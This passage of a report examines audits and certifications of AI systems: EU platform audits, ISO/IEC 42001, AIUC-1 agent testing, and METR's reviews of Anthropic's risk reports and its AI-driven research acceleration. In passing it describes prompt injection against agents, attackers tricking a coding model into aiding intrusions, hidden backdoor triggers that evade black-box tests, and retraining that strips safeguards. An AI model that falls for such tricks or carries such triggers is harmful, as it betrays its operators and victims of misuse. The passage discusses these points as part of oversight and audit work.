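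Fundamental rights are harder to audit. Suppose a platform uses a filter that removes 95% of illegal hate speech and mistakenly removes 2% of lawful posts. If 1,000 of a million posts are illegal, the filter removes 950 illegal posts and 19,980 lawful ones. An auditor can confirm that the platform measured these rates, that a manager approved them and that staff monitor them. But the auditor cannot use an accounting standard to decide whether it is reasonable to remove about 21 lawful posts for each illegal one, because that is a judgement about free expression.

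The Commission's rules require auditors to assess whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", including by comparing risks before and after the platform introduced the measures. But auditors must also base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies.

Most auditors have relied mainly on documents. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for Facebook mostly repeated the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions. Meta defined a "timely" response to a complaint, for example, as one made within 72 hours, and "frequently" breaking the rules as doing so seven times in a year. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel could not find a case in which it called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Publishing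 the definitions is still useful, because regulators and campaigners can now challenge them.

Auditors who do not interpret a rule can also miss failures. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save a user's choice of a feed without profiling, but EY did not mention the problem. Holznagel argues that auditors should have tested the platforms more widely, for example by sending them many reports of illegal content and tracking the responses, as testers did under an earlier German law.

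Holznagel is most critical of how auditors handled algorithms. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that its main factors matched the public description. This is far more access than most uninvited auditors get. Yet EY's report disclaimed any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms because, the report said, algorithms can behave unpredictably and reproduce their programmers' biases. He regards these as reasons to examine the algorithms more closely.

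Auditors also seem to have consulted few outsiders, although the rules require them to examine whether a platform tested its assumptions with the groups most at risk. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for a larger role for civil society in European AI audits. Otherwise, auditors may overlook the same people that company auditors rarely spoke to in the study by Schiff and colleagues.

### The auditors' reply

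The most contested practice is withholding a conclusion when the Commission is investigating. In the first round, EY did this for 14 provisions at Facebook, and KPMG for six at TikTok. The European Contact Group, which represents large accounting firms including EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, defends the practice in a position paper, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

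The rules give some basis for this, since they let an auditor explain why it could not reach reasonable assurance. But they do not require certainty, and an auditor can never be sure that nobody else has more evidence. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel argues that an investigation should count as a reason for doubt and so lead to more testing. FTI's audit of X showed that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation.

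The auditors' complaint about unclear standards is more persuasive. KPMG attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to the law's broad wording and asks for more guidance. At least three first-round reports, including those on Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None said that a particular feature should have had one, a judgment that would have required the auditor to decide how much risk was too much.

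The Commission's guidelines on protecting children, published in July 2025, seem to help auditors by giving them something more definite to check than the law's call for "appropriate and proportionate" measures. The guidelines state that asking users for their age is not enough, that sites with high-risk content need to verify it, and that platforms should not turn on AI chatbots automatically for children. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines. Regulators have also begun to report on the most common systemic risks across platforms (Scott 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*), although a list of risks does not establish how well a platform must deal with them.

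### Audits and enforcement

The Commission's enforcement decisions provide a limited check on the auditors' work. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, partly because X's public database of advertisements lacked essential information and was hard to use. The Commission was still investigating how X handled systemic risks, so the fine did not show whether FTI's main findings were correct.

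The Commission has also fined AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Because of the Commission's investigation, AliExpress's auditor gave no opinion in the first round on whether the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks. Readers of that report would have learned little about the problem that led to the fine. The Commission also preliminarily found that Temu had not done enough about illegal products (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

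The Commission and the auditors have concentrated on different problems. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information by January 2026. The most common subject was systemic risks, followed by recommender systems. In 2025 the auditors issued few negative conclusions on systemic risks and none on recommender systems. This pattern suggests that the audits are weakest on the subjects that concern the regulator most, although a request for information is not evidence of a breach.

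### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. This provides a check that does not depend on a firm the platform has hired. Article 40(12) separately covers data that is already public on the platform. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) contrasts this monitoring by outsiders with the audits under Article 37, which it predicts will support a new industry of algorithm auditors.

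Auditors reached no negative conclusions on Article 40 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that researchers can get the data they need. The detailed rules on access to internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, after the period the 2025 audits covered. Auditors marked the internal-data duties as not applicable for about half of the services, and for the others they assessed procedures that no researcher had yet used. On access to public data, they reached no conclusion for 24% of services, mainly because of Commission investigations.

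Audits and vetted research can support each other, because the Commission's rules allow auditors to use vetted researchers' published findings as evidence. For instance, a study showing that a recommender system promotes self-harm videos to teenagers would give an auditor good reason to test that system. Researchers can choose questions that the platform would rather avoid, but the platform doesn't have to respond to their findings in writing, as it does to its auditor's recommendations.

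## Certificates that AI suppliers show to business customers

A business choosing an AI supplier can seldom consult a public report like those the EU requires from large platforms. Suppliers usually offer a certificate instead. Suppose an online shop wants to buy an AI agent that answers customers' emails and issues refunds. The shop's managers need to know whether the agent might invent a refund policy, leak a customer's address or be tricked into paying a fraudster. The supplier may show them an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how the supplier manages AI, or an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers the agent and depends partly on technical tests.

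### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI.

| Requirement | What the organisation must do | What the refund agent's supplier might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Adopt an AI policy and make people responsible for it | A rule that a named manager approves each new power the agent gets |
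| Risk assessment | Identify and rate the risks from its AI, then decide how to treat them | An entry for fraudulent refunds, with a spending limit as the treatment |
| Impact assessment | Consider the consequences for individuals, groups and society | A review of how well the agent serves customers who write poor English |
| Controls | Choose measures to treat the risks, and justify the choice | Test records, logs and a complaints procedure |
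| Internal audit | Check at planned intervals that staff follow the system | A report on whether anyone raised the spending limit without approval |
| Management review | Have senior managers examine the results and order improvements | Minutes of a decision to lower the limit |

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls. An organisation can leave some out, but it has to explain why in a document called the statement of applicability.

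The impact assessment covers ethical risk. In the hypothetical benefits system, for example, the company would have to consider harm to claimants as well as its own losses. But each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, so two suppliers can hold the same certificate even if one tolerates far more wrongly refused refunds than the other.

### How a certification audit works

An initial audit has two stages. The auditors first read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the written procedures. The organisation has to correct any major failure before it receives the certificate.

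CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification*, a page advertising the firm's audits, describes a 30-minute opening meeting to confirm which AI systems the audit covers. The client then hands over its risk and impact assessments, its statement of applicability and evidence about its controls. The auditors do not have to test the systems, so their verification is mostly indirect. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

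Certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. The final draft (ISO, 2025) bars them from advising certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions.

The draft also requires a certifier to define what its auditors must know about AI, the relevant law and the client's industry. Auditing fraud detection software, for example, takes different knowledge from auditing medical imaging. A team can combine the expertise of several people. The certifier decides how long an audit should take based partly on how many people work on the client's AI. Headcount is a convenient measure, but it can understate the work an audit needs because a small team can run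 a system that affects millions of people.

Certifiers must have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This concerns damage from organisational failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO specifies that it is not product liability cover. A shop may therefore be unable to claim for an AI refund agent's mistakes.

ISO/IEC 42006 calls certification a "third-party" activity, although the organization being certified usually pays for it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the audited organization also pays for most third-party audits of algorithms.

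A customer should also check whether a recognised body has accredited the certifier. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* states that the firm is not accredited to certify against this standard. SIS Certifications' *ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence* advertises certification "in 30 Days". A small company with good records might manage that, but a month gives auditors little evidence of how a new management system works in practice.

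### What the scope covers

The scope statement determines which of the supplier's activities the certificate covers. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025) advises companies to state their role, such as AI developer or AI user, along with the activities covered and their boundaries.

The scope of these certificates can differ greatly. The certificate of Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, covers its use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes, and "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* lists three products: the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. Both companies can truthfully claim ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but a customer buying an AI agent would find Salesforce's scope more relevant.

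Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an accredited US certifier. According to Anthropic (2025), the certificate independently validates that the company has a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks" from its AI systems. The framework includes policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, information for users, and defined responsibilities. These are all company practices, and an auditor can confirm that Anthropic tests its models without grading any of them for honesty, bias or safety. A customer therefore cannot use the certificate to compare Claude with a competitor's model.

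Anthropic published the certificate on its Trust Center, a website for customers. A customer who relied on a public registry would learn less, because Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a general description of the standard and the date of the entry, but not the scope or findings. Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule that "unknown scope is not coverage", which they propose for individual audit records, would also suit a customer reading such a listing.

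Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, similarly warns that customers may mistake the findings of a narrow AI assessment for a broader endorsement (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai wants reports to state what the assessor excluded. Schellman sells such assessments, but this advice could make some of them look less impressive.

### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certification with insurance. It applies to AI agents, which can browse the web, run code or use other software with little supervision. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies meet the standard, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, supported by 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

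Schellman, which also audits companies against AIUC-1, describes how a supplier gets certified. AIUC's team first helps the supplier fix any gaps in its policies, practices and technology. AIUC then tests the working agent with realistic attacks, looking for problems such as:

- hallucinations, in which the agent makes up information;
- prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page to hijack the agent;
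- leaks of private data;
- unsafe use of other software;
- harmful answers.

Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the supplier meets the standard. Auditors review the supplier's controls every year, and the technical tests take place at least every quarter.

For the shop, the tests are the main advantage over ISO/IEC 42001. If the supplier has set a refund limit of $100, a tester can try to persuade the agent to refund $500. The result is evidence about the product the shop would use if the supplier tested the same version with similar settings.

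More frequent testing also finds faults sooner. If a fault can appear at any time of year, it will exist for six months on average before the next annual audit, but only about six weeks before the next quarterly test. An annual audit could also miss several model changes.

Passing the tests does not make a fault impossible. Suppose the agent reveals private data in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, and a tester tries 500 of them:

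chance of seeing at least one leak = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The tester would probably miss the fault. Four quarterly rounds would raise the chance of finding it to about 86% if nothing about the agent changed. A shop with 1,000 such conversations a day should expect about one leak a day. Skilled testers and attackers can both improve their odds by concentrating on likely weaknesses. A customer therefore needs to know whether the agent passed, how many attempts the tester made and how many succeeded.

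AIUC has an unusually large role in AIUC-1 certification. It wrote the standard, helps suppliers meet it, runs the tests and accredits the auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 divides this work among more organisations, and its certifiers are not allowed to help clients prepare. The AIUC-1 auditor gives a separate opinion, but much of the technical evidence comes from AIUC, which promotes the standard.

Many of the firms that recommend AIUC-1 also earn money from it. BSI sells audits of suppliers' operational controls, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promises buyers "credible, independent evidence". Sensiba, another audit firm, says that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of their controls for AIUC-1. The overlap could save a supplier work, and it gives Sensiba a second service to offer existing clients.

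### The pairing with SOC 2

Many software buyers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report. To produce one, a licensed accountant assesses the supplier's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The assessment must cover security, and the supplier can choose to add any of the other criteria, which are availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether systems process data correctly.

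The result is a report with the accountant's opinion. Suppliers usually share the report under a confidentiality agreement. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six or 12 months, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures. A customer can therefore learn much more from it than from a one-page certificate.

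In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint service that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai calls the service a promising step but adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results if assessors lack expertise or independence.

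In a SOC 2 examination of the refund agent, the accountant might check that only authorised staff can change the $100 limit. In the AIUC-1 tests, AIUC would try to make the agent exceed that limit. Neither part replaces the other, because an agent may ignore a limit that only authorised staff can change, and an agent that withstands every attack may become unsafe if any employee can change its settings.

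The SOC 2 criteria may soon change. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA has opened a public consultation on updating them, and Journal of Accountancy gives mid-January as the deadline for comments. If the criteria change, customers comparing two suppliers' reports will need to check which version each accountant used.

### The NIST framework as a voluntary guide

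Some suppliers have no certificate but say that they follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The law does not generally require companies to use this guide, and NIST does not certify those that do.

The framework divides the work into four functions:

1. **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and how staff should handle them.
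2. **Map:** work out what the system is for, who uses it and whom it could affect.
3. **Measure:** test and track the risks, including those that are hard to express in numbers.
4. **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, act on them and respond to incidents.

For the refund agent, a supplier might map the risk that customers with limited English receive worse service, measure it by sending matched complaints in fluent and broken English, and manage it by passing unclear messages to a person. NIST does not set a maximum gap in service between the two groups. A company can adapt the framework to its own circumstances, which makes it useful for internal planning. However, a customer who reads that a supplier is "aligned with NIST" still needs to ask who checked and what they found.

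### The EU's conformity assessments

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them in the EU. This procedure establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, technical documentation, accuracy, security and human oversight. Whether an outsider takes part depends on the type of system.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
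|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits | The provider |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant European standards or official specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI that forms a safety component of a product already under EU safety law, such as a lift | Whoever that product law requires, which may be an outside body |

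The outside bodies are called notified bodies because national governments notify the European Commission that these bodies are competent to do the work. For biometric systems meant for police or immigration authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

A provider that assesses its own system must check its quality management system, examine the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. A CE mark on a hiring tool therefore does not mean that an independent auditor has examined it. New York City does require an outside auditor, but only for a narrow calculation of bias in hiring, while the EU's requirements are much broader.

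These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the European standards that providers need for their assessments were not ready. Until then, a voluntary certificate may be the only outside evidence that the buyer of a hiring or credit-scoring tool receives, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

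An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, but most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to a particular product, so the certificate does not by itself show that a product complies. A supplier could have an excellent procedure for reviewing its AI and still sell a hiring tool with poor training data or incomplete documentation.

A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, which is older than the EU AI Act, does not lead authorities to presume that a system meets the Act's requirements. They presume that a system meets a requirement when the provider has followed a harmonised standard that covers it. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests and lists in the EU's Official Journal. *ISO 42001 Explained*, by DQS, a company that sells certification, notes that policy discussions on the Act refer to ISO/IEC 42001, but these references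 do not give the standard legal force.

A supplier can still reuse its risk assessments, test records and procedures when it prepares for the Act. ISO's draft also lets product certifiers take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating checks, but the product itself needs a separate assessment.

### Do certificates reduce reputational risk?

Companies that sell or hold certificates often say that certification builds trust. A brochure from BSI (2025) presents ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a signal that an organisation adheres to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". Anaplan, a software supplier that stands to gain from its own certificate, writes that a system audited in this way "actually proves" a supplier's commitments. The standard lets each organisation set its own limits on risk, so neither statement fits it.

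There is some evidence that buyers want certificates. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has added AIUC-1 to a registry so that businesses can find certified suppliers. KPMG, whose own AI agent has passed AIUC-1 certification, reports that more than 250 security leaders from large US companies belong to a group that helps shape the standard. KPMG also lists the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable as certified. This suggests that a certificate can help a supplier win business, though it may do so without making a scandal any less likely.

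A better test would compare incidents at certified and uncertified suppliers, and no such comparison seems to have been published for either standard. Even that comparison could mislead. Suppose careful suppliers have a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, careless suppliers have a 10% chance, and certification changes neither figure. Careful suppliers are more likely to apply:

| | Careful suppliers | Careless suppliers | Expected incidents |
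|---|---|---|---|
| 100 certified suppliers | 90 | 10 | 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 |
| 100 uncertified suppliers | 30 | 70 | 0.6 + 7.0 = 7.6 |

The certified group has little more than a third as many incidents as the uncertified group, although certification did not prevent any incidents. The certificate would still be a useful sign to customers that a supplier is careful. But getting certified would not help a careless supplier protect its reputation unless the work also changed how it built or managed its AI.

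Individual cases are hard to interpret too. In November 2025, ten months after announcing its certificate, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers, who had tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. The case shows that a certified developer's model can behave in ways that would alarm its customers. It does not show that Anthropic had breached ISO/IEC 42001, which does not require a company to prevent all misuse. Anthropic also found the attacks, closed the accounts and warned the victims, as a good management system should help it to do.

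Insurers could eventually provide stronger evidence, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million for its combination of a standard and insurance, and argues that "the premium becomes the audit". If certified agents led to fewer claims over several years, insurers could charge the agents' owners less, and customers could see the difference in price. The market is too young for that record to exist, and AIUC's funding is not evidence that the certificates work.

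Even a well-priced policy would cover only some harms, and Neely advises company directors to ask what an insurer has excluded. The price also doesn't reflect losses that nobody claims for. If the refund agent wrongly refuses $20 refunds to thousands of customers, few are likely to sue, so the insurer has little reason to charge more to cover the agent.

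## Outside auditors at the largest AI developers

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that the company has procedures for managing the risks of its AI, but not how large those risks are. In 2026 Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, examine one of the largest risks. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the development of the company's next AI. If models do more and more of the research that produces their successors, their abilities could grow faster than anyone can check them.

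METR works by agreement with Anthropic but took no fee, only free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It is therefore neither a commissioned auditor nor an uninvited one. In an older post, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. Its 2026 reviews nevertheless meet the definition of an audit in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, because they test a company's claims against stated criteria and end in published findings.

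### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and concluded that the evidence did not support Anthropic's verdict of "very low" risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the verdict because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it.

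The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

METR judged this section partly against Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments for handling increasingly dangerous models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy's early-warning threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, rather than, for example, a larger supply of computing power.

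In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording is accurate for that figure, but would also be accurate for 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

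METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but the evaluators think Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The threshold is meant to give notice before a danger arrives, so a company that is late to recognise it has crossed the threshold loses some of that notice.

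Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded from METR's later findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its stock market filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind.

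### What METR measured in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the same question with newer data. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to the project for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. At 40 hours a week, that comes to roughly 1,100 hours, a little over half the time AstraZeneca's audit took.

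Anthropic showed the evaluators training metrics, forecasts for a future model, its own analyses of the speed-up, and benchmark scores for models it had not released. The evaluators neither asked to try those models nor were given access to them, so they relied on the company's records and staff.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

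acceleration = yearly rise in score since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise in score before then

METR's main estimate was that scores are now rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

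The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. If its normal pace was 14 points a year rather than 10, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.4. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. An acceleration of two on METR's measure may therefore be less than two on the policy's.

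Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly grade the result. They would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

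In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may find nothing useful.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

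Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

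Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other laboratories.

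This reason is credible, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the risk that METR was studying. But a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders cannot tell why Anthropic removed any particular piece. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

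Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic varied during the autumn. For an evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review.

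| METR's work | Evidence METR used | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and tests over ten working days | Could edit; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section of the August report (20 October) | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Automated-research section and acceleration (5 November) | The private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |

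For the review without redactions, METR had only a document written by Anthropic, so a lack of redactions does not show that an auditor saw much. Wider access also does not always lead to heavy redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

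Midway through the autumn project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This gap is more serious than a redaction, because METR cannot vouch for evidence it never examined.

One remedy is to show the full report to a public authority, as platforms must do with their audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions if there would have been no report without them, but wants Congress to subpoena the complete evidence.

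### Why testing a model's answers is not enough

Mowshowitz points out that, once the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included, its progress can't be explained as a single jump in capabilities with the release of Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for that explanation, and testing those models could not have supplied the unreleased models' scores.

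Casper and colleagues argue more generally against relying on black-box access, because there are too many possible inputs to search. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it receives one particular sequence of five tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences, so an auditor who tried a million every second would need about 10 billion years to try them all. In practice, auditors guess which inputs matter and can easily miss a hidden trigger.

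Full access to a model gives auditors better ways to search for failures. They can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, and use them to adjust an input step by step towards one that causes a failure. They can also study the model's internal activity for signs of what it has learned. Neither method is certain to find a hidden trigger, but both give auditors more information than guessing would.

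Auditors with full access can also train the model further. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the knowledge, and a little extra training can reveal it. This matters if a thief could steal the model and remove its safeguards.

Black-box results can also mislead, because a developer that knows the test questions can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with access to training data and records of design decisions has a better chance of tracing a fault to its source and choosing tests the developer did not expect.

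Companies object that access could expose their secrets. When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. To protect these secrets, they propose letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, or having auditors work in secure rooms under strict contracts.

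Even with better access, auditors still have to work out what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgments whose evidence is hidden. If so, redactions like Anthropic's slow down the research that would make later audits more reliable.

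### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that auditors can use to tell readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Audits at the lower levels depend more on what the company chooses to supply.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader could believe |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly examines a particular system | The findings about that system are sound if the company's information is accurate |
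| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The findings say something about the company as a whole and depend less on its word |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The auditor is unlikely to have missed a major problem because of a narrow scope or an unchecked claim |
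| AAL-4 | Does enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The company has not misled the auditor about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems). They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. To rule out deception, for instance, an auditor would have to know that the company had not kept a second set of records.

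METR's November assessment seems to fall between the first two levels. Its staff saw a lot of confidential material, but they studied only one question, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Readers have good reason to believe that METR's conclusions reflect the evidence it saw, but less reason to think it saw everything relevant.

The proposal also calls for audits of whole companies, because a harmless-looking model can become dangerous if a company protects it poorly, and even a model the company never releases can do damage when its own staff use it. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring between full audits, with findings that expire when the facts behind them change. As an example of what can go wrong between audits, Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses, that affected its protection against chemical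 and biological weapons. The gap had gone unnoticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 certificate, helped write the proposal. These organisations could gain work or influence if developers adopted the proposal. They bring practical knowledge to it, but their involvement is also a reason to look for support from people who would not do the audits.

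### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. OpenAI made a similar promise that month, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

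Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should examine the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

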